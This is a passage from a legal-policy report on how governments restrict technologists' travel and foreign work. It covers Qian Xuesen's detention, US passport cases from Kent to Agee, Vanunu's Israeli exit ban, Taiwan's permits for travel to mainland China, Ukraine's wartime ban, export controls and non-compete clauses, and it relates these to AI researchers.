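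China did not accept that the obstruction had ended. In *An Analysis of the Third Meeting* (1955), an instruction to Wang, the PRC Foreign Ministry criticised the delegation for failing to rebut Johnson forcefully and cited Qian's letter. On 8 August Wang complained that immigration officers were still interrogating everyone who wanted to leave, according to Johnson's *Telegram 354 from Geneva*. On 10 September the two governments announced an agreement on the return of civilians. A week later Qian was due to sail from Los Angeles on the *President Cleveland*.

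Some accounts call Qian's release a trade, but it seems more like two governments making concessions in the hope of getting others than an agreed exchange. Qi writes in *Qian Xuesen* that Washington released him in exchange for captured pilots, and danieltanfh95 describes a swap of one man for eleven. The dates fit, and the talks almost certainly explain why his order ended that week. But the United States had already lifted all the other orders, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Johnson in *Telegram 360 to Geneva* that the concession put him "in strong position" to demand the release of every American.

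### What the detention achieved

In 1956 Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy, and he later played a leading part in the country's missile and space programmes. Many writers therefore regard his treatment by the United States as a disastrous mistake. Withdrawing his clearance seems to have prompted him to leave. Detaining him cannot have done so, because he had already booked his passage, but it may have removed any wish to return. Von Kármán remembered him as bitter about how the government had treated him.

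The detention did keep Qian out of China for five years, during which he did no classified work. Danieltanfh95 reports that President Dwight Eisenhower approved the release on the grounds that Qian's secrets were outdated and already known in the Soviet bloc. If so, the detention had served its narrow purpose of letting his information age. But it did not reduce his skill, since he kept teaching at Caltech and in 1954 published an influential book on engineering cybernetics, the theory of controlling complex machines. China gained a man who could still train engineers and organise a research programme.

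The delay's effect on China's missile programme is much less certain. China did not set up the programme until 1956, and its first rockets copied Soviet designs. If Qian had returned earlier, the programme might have started sooner, or he might have spent those years with little to work with in a poor country fighting a war in Korea. Nor can anyone show that China would have failed without him. Officials in 1950 could not know how his career would turn out, so his later success does not prove that Kimball was right about the danger. The fact that China later built good missiles does not by itself show that releasing him was foolish.

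The other detainees are better evidence about the policy as a whole, since they were not chosen for their later fame. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 752 to Geneva*, a cable from September 1955, reported that only 36 of the 129 people under orders in March had since left the country. Dulles had written in 1954 that eight to ten detainees had repeatedly sought permission to leave. Some of the rest may have given up, as many Soviet Jews did, but most apparently stayed once they were free to go. The government had been restraining the whole group to stop a small number from leaving, and it considered few of that number dangerous.

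### Passports refused to American scientists

The government could not serve these orders on its own citizens, but it could refuse them passports. Under rules in force from 1952, the State Department denied passports to Communist Party members and to people whose travel it believed would advance the communist movement. Officials had already been refusing passports to scientists before then. The chemist Martin Kamen, a discoverer of carbon-14, had no passport from 1947 to 1955.

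Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist and a critic of nuclear weapons, applied early in 1952 for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins. The State Department replied that his trip would not be in the best interests of the United States. He swore that he was not a Communist and appealed to Truman, without success. After protests from scientists, he received a limited passport that summer and visited England and France. Officials obstructed his travel again in the following years, but they let him go to Stockholm in 1954 to collect the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

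Officials refused to let Pauling travel to London, where he meant to discuss proteins, because of his politics. Nobody claimed that he would reveal a secret there. His case differs in this respect from the orders against Chinese scientists, but in both, an official's suspicion was enough to stop someone from travelling.

Because of the refusal, Pauling missed a meeting at which other scientists wanted to question his work, and he spent months arguing with officials. The evidence is poor for the popular story that the refusal also kept him from discovering the structure of DNA by preventing him from seeing Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. His colleague Robert Corey saw some of her pictures in England that spring, and Pauling did not visit her laboratory when he was in England a few months later.

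### Kent v. Dulles (1958)

The painter Rockwell Kent wanted to visit England and attend a peace congress in Helsinki. The State Department refused him a passport because of his alleged communist associations, and would not consider his application further unless he swore an affidavit about Communist Party membership. Kent declined on principle and sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, so the government may not take it away without due process of law. But the Court held only that Congress had not authorised such refusals, and did not decide whether it could. Secretaries of state had mostly refused passports to people whose citizenship or allegiance was in doubt, or who were breaking the law. The Court would not assume that Congress had meant to let them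 refuse people for their beliefs or associations as well.

The Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles* on the same day as *Kent v. Dulles*, and Dayton's case is closer to a strategic technologist's situation. Weldon Bruce Dayton, an American physicist, had accepted a research post at the Tata Institute in Bombay. The State Department refused him a passport, partly because a confidential file linked him to people it suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring. Dayton won for the same reason as Kent. The majority did not rule on the secret evidence or consider whether the government could stop a physicist from leaving because of his expertise, since the department had not given his expertise as a reason.

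Eisenhower asked Congress for the missing authority within weeks. Congress did not pass the law he wanted.

### Aptheker v. Secretary of State (1964)

An older law, however, applied specifically to Communists. The Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950 made it a crime for a member of a registered communist organisation to apply for or use a passport. After years of litigation, this ban took effect against the Communist Party. The State Department then revoked the passports of Herbert Aptheker, a historian who edited the party's theoretical journal, and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, who chaired the party.

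This time the Court had to answer the constitutional question, and it struck the provision down by six votes to three. The Court objected that the ban applied to every member, including people who did not know the party's aims or took no part in its work. It also applied whether someone wanted to visit a sick relative or meet a foreign agent, and regardless of how sensitive the destination was. Congress had less drastic means of protecting security. More than forty years later, the European Court of Human Rights raised much the same objections to Russia's law in Arkady Bartik's case.

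*Aptheker* is the high point of American protection for foreign travel. It is of limited use as a precedent for technologists because the law at issue punished membership of a political party. A narrower statute, based on what a particular person was likely to do abroad, would avoid most of the Court's criticisms.

### Zemel v. Rusk (1965)

Louis Zemel had a passport and wanted to visit Cuba as a tourist, to satisfy his curiosity and become a better-informed citizen. The United States had broken off relations with Cuba in 1961 and required special permission to travel there, which the State Department refused to give him.

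The Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three. It found that the Passport Act of 1926 allowed the executive to restrict travel to particular countries, as the executive had done before. Zemel could not rely on *Kent*, because the department had refused him for foreign policy reasons that applied to everyone, not because of his beliefs. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing less than three years after the missile crisis, cited the "weightiest considerations of national security". Zemel also argued that the ban stopped him from learning about Cuba, but the Court held that freedom of speech does not include an unlimited right to gather information.

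The ruling concerned a single destination and left Zemel free to travel almost anywhere else. The Danish restriction on conflict zones that the Strasbourg court accepted in 2022 was similarly limited. The American restriction also proved hard to enforce, since the Court held in *United States v. Laub* (1967) that people who left for Cuba with otherwise valid passports had committed no crime under the departure law, even though those passports were not valid for Cuba. Congress narrowed the power in 1978, and the department may now restrict passports for a country only in case of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers.

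### Haig v. Agee (1981)

Philip Agee, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer, announced in 1974 that he would expose the agency's officers and agents and drive them out of the countries where they worked. He then travelled from country to country doing so. In December 1979, while he was living in West Germany, the State Department revoked his passport under a regulation covering people whose activities abroad were causing or likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

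The Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. Congress had never expressly authorised the regulation, but the majority inferred its consent because Congress had known that the executive claimed this power and had not intervened. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that *Kent* had required an actual practice of refusing passports on such grounds, and that the government could point to very few cases. The majority distinguished *Kent* as a case about beliefs rather than conduct like Agee's. It described the freedom to travel abroad with a passport as "subordinate to national security and foreign policy considerations", and held that the government could revoke the passport without a prior hearing if it provided a statement of reasons and a prompt hearing afterwards.

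Much of the change between 1964 and 1981 is due to differences in the facts. Aptheker had joined a party, whereas Agee had announced a plan and spent years carrying it out. Agee also conceded, for the purposes of the case, that his activities were causing serious damage, so the judges never had to test the government's prediction. But the legal standard had also become easier for the government to meet. In *Aptheker* the Court considered whether the government could have used less drastic means, while in *Agee* it asked little more than whether the rule was reasonable. Lower courts have followed the later approach. In *Eunique v. Powell* (2002) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of a passport to a woman who owed child support, and in *Maehr v. Department of State* (2021) another upheld the revocation of a passport over a tax debt.

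### What the government can still do to a citizen

Passports matter more now than when Kent sued. GovInfo's *Aliens and Nationality*, the official text of the immigration statutes, shows that section 1185 of title 8 makes it unlawful for a citizen to leave without a valid United States passport, subject to exceptions the president allows. This rule applied only during a war or proclaimed emergency until a 1978 amendment extended it to all times, though the amendment also removed the section's own penalty clause. The State Department has also kept the regulation it used against Agee, so it can in effect ban a citizen from leaving.

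An American engineer who had publicly promised to build weapons software for a hostile government would be in a position like Agee's. One who had rare skills and wanted a job in Paris would not be, because the regulation concerns damaging activities and that engineer has not undertaken any. Most realistic situations would fall between these two. The government might argue that working for a certain foreign laboratory is itself the damaging activity. The courts did not resolve that question in any of the four cases, and a court would probably want evidence about the particular job.

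### What it can still do to a foreigner

The power over foreigners is much more explicit. Under section 1185, they may leave only under "reasonable rules, regulations, and orders" that the president prescribes. As of July 2026, those rules were in 8 CFR 215.3, an immigration regulation (eCFR, *Controls of Aliens Departing from the United States; Electronic Visa Update System*), and 22 CFR 46.3, a State Department regulation dating from 1957 (eCFR, *Control of Aliens Departing from the United States*). The two regulations list almost identical grounds for stopping someone from leaving.

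Paragraph (i) covers any foreigner whose "technical or scientific training and knowledge" could help a present or future enemy defeat the military operations of the United States or its partners. The person need not have access to secrets or intend to help the enemy. By contrast, paragraph (a), on people who hold defence information, applies only if officials believe the person is likely to disclose it. Permanent residents count as foreigners, so the rule would cover someone in Qian's position today. Two other paragraphs are also broad. One covers anyone needed for an official investigation, which was roughly China's ground for holding the Manus founders, and the other covers any case of "a similar character".

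An officer who has reason to believe that a foreigner falls under one of these grounds must serve a written order. The order becomes final after 15 days unless the person asks for a hearing. At the hearing the person may have a lawyer, call witnesses and see the government's evidence, except anything confidential. The officials deciding the case may rely on that confidential material, and there is no administrative appeal from their decision. The State Department can allow a departure at any time if it considers this in the national interest.

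These rules comply better with Article 12 of the ICCPR than China's reported approval system does, because they are public, require an individual order, and offer a hearing. But the UN Human Rights Committee has said that holding state secrets is not a sufficient reason to stop someone from leaving, and paragraph (i) comes close to what it rejected by making general expertise enough. The rules also set no maximum length for an order and do not require officials to consider milder measures. Courts have little guidance on these rules, because the four Supreme Court cases all involved citizens.

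There seems to be no public record of a recent order under paragraph (i). TRAC's *Travel control of citizens and aliens*, a page of federal court statistics, lists six prosecutions and five convictions under section 1185 in the 2026 fiscal year, but the section also covers illegal entry and false documents, so these figures do not show that anyone was prosecuted for leaving. The regulations look neglected, since they still mention the Canal Zone and assign decisions to the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which no longer exists. Congress has transferred the service's functions to other agencies, so an order would not necessarily fail because the service is gone, but the government would have to defend a procedure it appears not to have used for decades.

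An order barring a scientist from leaving would be easier to enforce at an airport today than in 1950. Immigration rules now let officials photograph any foreigner who is leaving, and *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (2026), a post on the legal blog EB-5 Insights, explains that wider biometric checks improve the government's ability to verify departures. The checks' stated purpose is to identify people and detect immigration violations, but they could also identify a researcher on a list of people barred from leaving.

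No official appears to have proposed using the departure rules on AI staff. The closest recent idea was to bar foreign employees of American AI laboratories from the most advanced models. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Trump administration officials floated this but left it out of an executive order in June after companies objected. That same month, an export-control order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two models for more than two weeks. Neither measure would have stopped anyone from leaving the country, and a researcher shut out of the work, as Qian was in 1950, might have had more reason to leave.

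## Exit restrictions in Israel, Taiwan and Ukraine

Other democracies have restricted who can leave much more recently than the United States. Since 2004, Israel has refused to let one former nuclear technician leave. Taiwan requires some researchers to get permission before they visit mainland China, and Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving since Russia's full-scale invasion.

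### Israel's orders against Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked at Israel's secret nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. In 1986 he gave the Sunday Times of London photographs and a detailed account of the site. This evidence suggested that Israel had material for up to 150 nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage.

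Two days before Mordechai Vanunu's release from prison in April 2004, Israeli authorities issued two orders. The interior minister barred him from leaving the country for twelve months. The general in charge of the army's Home Front Command prohibited him for six months from having any contact with foreigners, entering embassies or going within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing without permission. Officials had also considered detaining him without trial, but thought this too severe after such a long sentence.

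The exit ban rests on a 1948 emergency regulation that lets the minister stop a person from leaving "if there is reason to suspect" that the departure might endanger the state's security. Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty guarantees the right to leave but did not repeal older laws. The Supreme Court of Israel (2004) therefore upheld the regulation when Vanunu challenged the orders, but it held that each order had to serve the regulation's purpose and be proportionate to the harm it did to him.

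### The evidence about what Vanunu knew

The state argued that Vanunu had not told the Sunday Times everything and intended to publish the rest. Shortly before his release, officials had searched his cell and found notebooks in which he had reconstructed Dimona's buildings and processes from memory, with many diagrams. His lawyers said he had written them to keep his mind active in isolation. The judges did not believe this, because he had translated the Hebrew notes into English. They also relied on his letters, in which he had written in 1998 that he would publish all his secrets as soon as he was free, and in 2000 that he would be willing to work for foreign espionage agencies.

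Frank Barnaby, a nuclear expert who had questioned Vanunu for the newspaper, said that in 1986 Vanunu had disclosed all he knew. The state's experts told the judges that the notebooks contained unpublished secrets. They gave this evidence in a closed session without Vanunu or his lawyers, who had consented to this. The judges accepted the evidence and dismissed the petition. They found a partial restriction inadequate because Israel could not control what Vanunu did abroad. They also noted that the minister would have to reassess the danger before renewing the ban.

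Russia never gave the Strasbourg court evidence like this about both what a person knew and what he meant to do with it. But the court's main objection to the Russian ban, that a person can disclose a secret without travelling, also applies to Israel. Vanunu's lawyer Avigdor Feldman raised it in 2013, pointing out, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Vanunu could have revealed secrets remotely and had chosen not to.

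Israel can answer that it also restricts Vanunu's communications. In *40 years later*, an article for a medical campaign against nuclear weapons, Hall (2026) reports that the authorities still monitor Vanunu's phone and internet use. Leaving would free him from these controls, so the exit ban does more to protect the secrets than Russia's did. But this argument depends on restricting his conversations as well as his travel, as the Soviet Union did to its citizens. Even the judges who upheld the domestic restrictions in 2004 conceded that these were "not very efficient".

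### Twenty-two years of renewals

Vanunu's information dates from 1985 at the latest. Feldman argued in 2013 that it was too old to threaten the state. The state submitted secret reports in which experts said it was still relevant. The court accepted the reports and described the restrictions as preventive rather than punitive. Another refusal in 2014 kept Vanunu from attending events in Britain. Amnesty International's *Israel* (2014) then called his knowledge "irrelevant today" and described the ban as an attempt to keep punishing him.

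Old nuclear information can still be harmful, since a plant may use the same buildings and processes for decades. But Vanunu cannot contest the experts' conclusions without seeing them, and nobody outside the closed hearings can judge who is right. The evidence of his intentions is also ageing. The letters and notebooks that persuaded the court in 2004 date from his imprisonment, much of which he spent in solitary confinement.

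The courts have also held Vanunu's breaches of the orders against him. He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for contact with foreigners. In one refusal, according to Ynet's *High Court rejects Vanunu's petition*, the judges wrote that the picture might have been different if he had been trustworthy. Feldman replied to such criticism that nobody had accused Vanunu of telling these foreigners anything about the nuclear programme. The breaches show that he disobeys the restrictions, but they are weaker evidence that he would disclose secrets.

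Israel has loosened the restrictions on Vanunu only slightly. Nearly eleven years after his release, the state agreed that he could talk to a foreigner without permission if they met by chance in a public place, talked for no more than 30 minutes and did not meet again. +972 Magazine's *High Court* reports that the judges approved this change and left the other restrictions in place, though they gave some weight to the time that had passed. Vanunu gave up the concession as unworkable.

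In 2015 Vanunu married a Norwegian professor, and in 2017 Norway offered to let him live with her in Oslo, but Israel refused to let him leave. The court rejected another petition in December 2019, finding that he still held dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. The court also urged the state to keep looking for ways to ease his conditions. In July 2024 Vanunu wrote that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year. Hall reported in September 2026 that he still could not leave.

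Israel's restrictions on Vanunu clearly have a permitted aim under Article 12(3) of the ICCPR, because protecting unpublished nuclear secrets serves national security. Their proportionality is harder to defend the longer they last. Since completing his sentence, Vanunu has waited more than three times as long as the seven years at issue in González del Río v. Peru. Each order lasts only a year, but the regulation sets no limit on renewals. If the state can rely indefinitely on what he remembers and once intended, the annual review may never end the restrictions. Israel also cannot rely on the derogation it notified on ratifying the ICCPR, because that covers only the article on arrest and detention.

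### Taiwan's permits for travel to mainland China

Taiwan's exit restriction depends on a researcher's work and applies to one destination. The authorities do not need evidence that the researcher plans to disclose anything. DIGITIMES traces the policy to the February 2021 break-up of Hestia Power, a chip design company partly owned by a Taiwanese research institute. Key technologies and staff then moved to a company of the same name in Shanghai.

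Taiwan's parliament amended the law on relations with mainland China on 20 May 2022, and the new travel provisions took effect on 28 April 2023. Article 9 covers people working on "national core key technologies" in projects that government bodies commission, subsidise or fund above a certain level. Before each visit to the mainland, they need approval from a panel that includes the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy towards China. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the job or the government's support ends.

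The rules for identifying these projects narrow the group considerably. The expected results must involve a technology on an official list, and government bodies must provide more than half of the budget. At least five academics, industry experts and officials review each project and invite its leader to explain the work. If they decide it qualifies, the organisation running it names the leader and the staff who know its technical secrets. The funding body then sends the list to the immigration agency and must notify everyone on it.

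DIGITIMES reports that the government announced the first 22 technologies in December 2023 and later added 10 more. The provisions therefore apparently covered nobody for the first seven months after they took effect. The funding threshold also excludes many people with valuable skills. An engineer who develops a new chip process using only a company's money does not need a permit, although Chinese competitors may want that knowledge more than the results of a public research project.

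Taipei Times (2021) reported that the Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group in Taiwan, wanted the government to extend the draft travel rule to more people because the group thought the rule would not do enough to prevent the theft of trade secrets. A commentary in Taipei Times (2022) said the amendments were necessary for national security but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology.

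### What a Taiwanese researcher may travel for

Current staff may apply for the permit only for certain reasons. An official guide lists visits to a spouse or close relative registered on the mainland, a family illness or death, and exchanges related to work. A researcher with no family there apparently cannot take a holiday in Shanghai. The application form also lists tourism, but former staff use the same form and may be allowed more reasons.

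Applicants must submit an itinerary and supporting papers, such as an invitation, at least seven working days before they leave, though officials can waive the deadline in an emergency. They need approval even to change planes on the mainland. After returning to Taiwan, they must report the trip to the body that employed or funded them.

Anyone who goes without permission faces an administrative fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, about $65,000 to $325,000 at the exchange rate Taiwan News used in 2023. The authorities do not have to show that the traveller disclosed anything. It is unclear whether they have fined anyone under the core-technology provision, and a violation could be hard to detect because a researcher can fly to Tokyo without this permit and continue to Shanghai.

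In January 2026 the printed text of Article 9 still contained the requirement. The government had amended the permit regulations the previous month, but they still provided for joint review by the security and civilian agencies.

Taiwan cannot join the ICCPR because the United Nations does not treat it as a state, but a 2009 Taiwanese statute gave the covenant the force of domestic law. Taiwan's permit system meets the covenant's requirement of a clear legal basis well, because researchers can read the rules, the funding body tells them they are on the list, and they know when the restriction ends. It is clearer in these respects than China's reported approval system for AI specialists.

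Taiwan has more difficulty showing that its restrictions serve a permitted aim. According to *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations*, a summary by the law firm Lee and Li, core technologies include those whose loss would significantly damage industrial competitiveness or economic development. Article 12(3) does not allow a state to restrict departure to protect either one. The government could argue that Taiwan's industrial strength is part of its security, since Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out force. That argument is persuasive for some military and chip technologies, but the government would have to make it for each technology separately.

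The permit may also be unnecessary. A Chinese company can recruit a Taiwanese engineer in Tokyo or over a video call, and stealing core-technology trade secrets already carries up to 12 years in prison under the 2022 amendments. Travel to mainland China is particularly risky because police there can question visitors and search their devices. That is a reason to restrict travel to the mainland, but it would not justify keeping a researcher from going to Japan.

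Taiwan also has a broader control over people who handle state secrets. The application form, which covers former staff too, has a separate line for recording official approval to leave Taiwan itself. This control is closer to the Russian rule than the core-technology permit is, although Taiwanese officials can approve a trip.

### Ukraine's wartime ban

Ukraine introduced martial law and general mobilisation in February 2022 and stopped men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. The ban does not depend on a man's expertise, so it applies equally to a software engineer and a baker. Komersant's *Cabinet of Ministers allows men under 22 to travel abroad* lists exceptions for groups such as people with disabilities, parents of many children, volunteers and drivers who carry humanitarian supplies.

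Ukraine's exit ban also covered men too young to be conscripted. The army could conscript only men aged 25 to 60, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian government allows men aged 18-22 to go abroad*, but the ban began at 18. On 12 August 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked the government to let men up to 22 leave. According to the official website of the President of Ukraine, this would help young people keep their ties with the country and study, mainly at home. The reasoning was presumably that families would no longer feel they had to send their sons abroad before they turned 18.

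The government adopted Resolution No. 1031 two weeks later. It freed men aged 18 to 22 inclusive from the restriction, except for certain officials such as ministers and their deputies, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet publishes resolution regarding travel abroad for men* (2025). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows travel abroad for men under 22* (2025), the change also covered men already abroad, so they could come home and leave again.

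The rules had not changed again by the autumn of 2026. In August, men aged 50 to 60 still needed a specific legal exception to leave (24 Канал, *Виїзд за кордон та мобілізація чоловіків 50*, 2026). At the end of October, the general exemption for younger men still stopped at 22, under conditions set out in 24 Канал's *Выезд за границу до 25 лет* (2026). Немченко (2026) reported that month, in *Выпустят ли за границу мужчин 23–24 лет*, that a petition to extend the exemption to men aged 23 and 24 had only 203 of the 25,000 signatures it needed.

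The exemption is easy to reverse because it is part of a government resolution rather than an act of parliament. Dunina's *Resolution on border crossing by 18-22 year olds* quotes the lawyer Valentyn Serkov, who warned that ministers could ban travel again at any time. Employers may press them to do so. In May 2026, 24 Канал ran a headline about the harm to Ukrainian business from young people going abroad. Under Article 12(3), however, the government would need a military reason to reverse the change.

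### Evasion

The BBC reported in November 2023 that nearly 20,000 men had left Ukraine illegally for neighbouring countries since the invasion, and that the Ukrainian authorities had caught another 21,113 trying. Some swam across rivers or walked over the border at night, while others used fraudulently obtained exemption papers. The ban also puts pressure on the people who enforce it. In 2026 a Ukrainian court punished a border guard for letting her own son through.

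These figures show that even a country at war, with guarded borders and a strong reason to enforce its ban, could not stop everyone from leaving. They do not show that the ban failed, since millions of men stayed, though many would have stayed anyway. The ban also discouraged some of the men who escaped from coming back. Serkov pointed out that the 2025 resolution made no provision for men under 22 who had crossed illegally and wanted to return.

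### How the ban stands up to Article 12

Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was derogating from Article 12. It easily meets the requirement of an emergency, since a full-scale invasion is the clearest example of one. Even without derogation, Ukraine has a good argument under Peltonen v. Finland, the military service case, because Finland was at peace then and Ukraine urgently needs soldiers.

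It is harder to show that the situation strictly requires so broad a ban. Peltonen concerned one man, whereas Ukraine restricts millions without first checking whether the army needs each of them. Checking every man individually during an invasion would be slow, which may justify a general rule with exceptions. That justification weakens as a war continues and the authorities have time to examine individual cases.

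The ban also applies only to men, and Article 4 prohibits emergency measures that discriminate solely on the ground of sex. The government can reply that conscription applies to men, but this is a weaker defence of the ban for men the army cannot call up.

Neither the UN Human Rights Committee nor the European Court of Human Rights seems to have ruled on Ukraine's exit ban. Denmark's rule on conflict zones is a weak precedent for it, since Danes could still travel elsewhere. The European Court would probably give Ukraine much more freedom than a country at peace, at least to restrict men liable to conscription. Men aged 23 and 24 have the strongest complaint because they are not yet liable. Ukraine already lets 22-year-olds leave, and they are only a year or so further from conscription. That would weaken any argument that men aged 23 and 24 must stay because they will soon be liable and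 may not come back.

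## Controls on foreign work and knowledge transfer that leave people free to travel

A government at war may need its citizens to stay in the country, but a government worried about what an engineer knows has the narrower aim of keeping that knowledge from certain foreigners. It can do this with a foreign-work control, which leaves people free to travel but restricts the work they may do for foreigners or the knowledge they may pass to them. Because Article 12(3) of the ICCPR requires the least intrusive measure that might work, a government that wants an exit ban has to show why such a control would fail.

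### Export licences for technical knowledge

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses technology that has both civilian and military uses, and the State Department licenses military technology. Emailing a controlled design abroad is an export. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, for example by showing a design to a colleague, also counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is called a "deemed export". American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, can receive the technology without a licence. China's rules on outbound investment similarly treat sending technical staff abroad as a possible technology export.

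According to JD Supra, the US Commerce Department determines nationality only by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department also considers earlier ones. A Canadian engineer who grew up in Iran would count as Canadian under Commerce's rules, but as both Canadian and Iranian under State's. Both sets of rules exempt published information and most basic research that scientists intend to publish, so an AI researcher can discuss a published paper in Beijing without a licence. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

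In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking the military export rules. Kidwell, in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, calls it the first conviction for a deemed export. Roth had worked on an Air Force contract for plasma devices to steer small military drones. He let a Chinese doctoral student see controlled reports, and an Iranian student had access to the test equipment.

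The university's export-control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and that he could not take any to China. In May 2006 he flew there to lecture, carrying a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop with controlled files. Nobody opened the files during the trip, but he had the Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations*, the jury found him guilty on all 17 counts, including 15 for illegal exports that then carried up to ten years in prison each. The judge sentenced him to four years, which he began serving in 2012 after his appeals failed.

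Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the items were on the official list of military goods. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Roth* (2011) that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. A professor who made an honest mistake would not have been guilty under that standard, but the warnings Roth had ignored were strong evidence that he knew.

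Roth was free to travel, and he could have given the same lectures lawfully if he had left the project data in Knoxville. Russia's travel ban failed at the European Court of Human Rights because the government could not connect the journey to the loss of a secret. The law used against Roth avoided that problem by punishing the disclosure itself. But the case against him depended on files and emails, and prosecutors would have had much more trouble proving what he explained in person.

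### When the export is a skill

The military export rules also cover "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design or operate military equipment. In 2021 the Justice Department applied them to three former American intelligence and military employees who had hacked for the United Arab Emirates. The men first worked there for an American contractor, CyberPoint, which had a licence. When an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project in late 2015, CyberPoint warned its staff that they would need a new licence. The three continued without one and helped DarkMatter obtain and use "zero-click" tools, which break into a phone without its owner doing anything.

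Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men cooperated, gave up their security clearances and paid penalties that The Record, citing court documents, put at $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000. Van Grack and Folio (2021), in *Prosecuting Project Raven*, called the outcome extraordinarily lenient. They suggested that prosecutors would have struggled to prove the men knew they were breaking the law, because so many other former officials had done similar work on the project. They expected the department to be harsher next time, and noted that a senior official had cited the case as an example of policing the transfer of "human knowledge".

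An AI engineer's value to a foreign employer also lies largely in skill, so this case is a more useful precedent than Roth's. It is limited, however, because the men's work involved a hacking system that counted as military equipment, and training a commercial AI model would not normally involve such equipment.

### Permission to work for a foreign government

Congress has since made the rules for former intelligence staff much clearer. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers posts that an agency head has designated because they give access to exceptionally sensitive matters. People who leave these posts may never do security-related work for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, or for companies those governments control or mainly fund. The ban lasts 30 months for all other foreign governments. The agency head can waive either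 ban for up to five years at a time, after finding that the work would not harm national security. Former staff must report any such work every year, indefinitely. Knowingly breaking the ban or failing to report carries up to five years in prison.

The agencies must tell staff about these restrictions in writing, and Congress required them to explain how people can opt out of designated posts. This partly meets the Strasbourg court's objection that Russian engineers had not freely agreed to their travel ban, although turning down a post may still damage a career. There seems to be no public record of a prosecution under the law.

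Australia's law covers more people. Since May 2024, some former defence staff have needed a "foreign work authorisation" before they work for a foreign military or government body, including a state-owned enterprise. The Australian Department of Defence says this requirement depends partly on a person's former job and how long ago they left it. A second rule applies to all citizens and permanent residents, whatever their career, who train a foreign military or government in military tactics or in the use of listed military technology. The department's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets* (2026) lists work for New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada as exempt, and gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison.

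The department assesses the risk of each job and can give permission for up to three years, after which the person must apply again. It says it does not want to stop former staff working abroad and is concerned only with people who harm Australia's security, deliberately or not. The first charge does not fit that description well, because it involves work for a country Australia supports. In the Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026), police allege that a 25-year-old reservist served as a drone operator for Ukraine without permission. A government can more easily prove that someone lacked a permit than that they gave away a secret, but a permit rule will also catch people whose work did little or no harm.

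### Americans in Chinese chip-making

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted Americans' work in a largely civilian industry. It required "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a licence to support advanced chip-making in China, even when the equipment involved had no American origin. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* covers people who authorise or make deliveries of such equipment, or service it. In most cases the department presumes that it will refuse a licence. Criminal violations of the export-control statute carry up to 20 years in prison.

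The regulation exempts clerical work and Americans employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so it mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. It does not forbid them to hold those jobs. Another part of the regulation comes close to forbidding some jobs, because it requires Americans to get a licence for any employment they know may assist the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries.

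Companies reacted to the chip rule within days. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, according to a South China Morning Post source. The Dutch company ASML told its staff in the United States to stop dealing with Chinese customers, Fortune (2022) reported. The Financial Times then reported that the memory-chip maker YMTC was losing Americans in core technical posts. TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*, relaying that report, says that YMTC asked them to leave, while TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) says that YMTC allowed them to resign.

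### Non-compete and paid-notice clauses

Employers can restrict a departing researcher without government involvement. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set period, and a paid-notice clause keeps the employee on the payroll without working during that period. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used such terms to keep some UK-based staff from joining competitors for up to a year. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it is no broader than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all of them.

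If a researcher breaks a valid clause, the employer can ask a court to order the researcher to stop or to award damages, but the researcher has committed no crime. A company in Shanghai could ignore a London court's order unless a Chinese court enforced it. The clauses protect the employer's interests, which may differ from the state's. A British laboratory might care more about losing someone to a rival in San Francisco than to a military institute it does not compete with. The employer can also release any researcher from the clause.

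The advantages of paid notice over the Russian travel ban are that the employee receives a salary throughout and the restriction ends after months instead of years. AI changes so fast that much of what a person knows about a laboratory's plans may be out of date within a year, though their general skill will remain.

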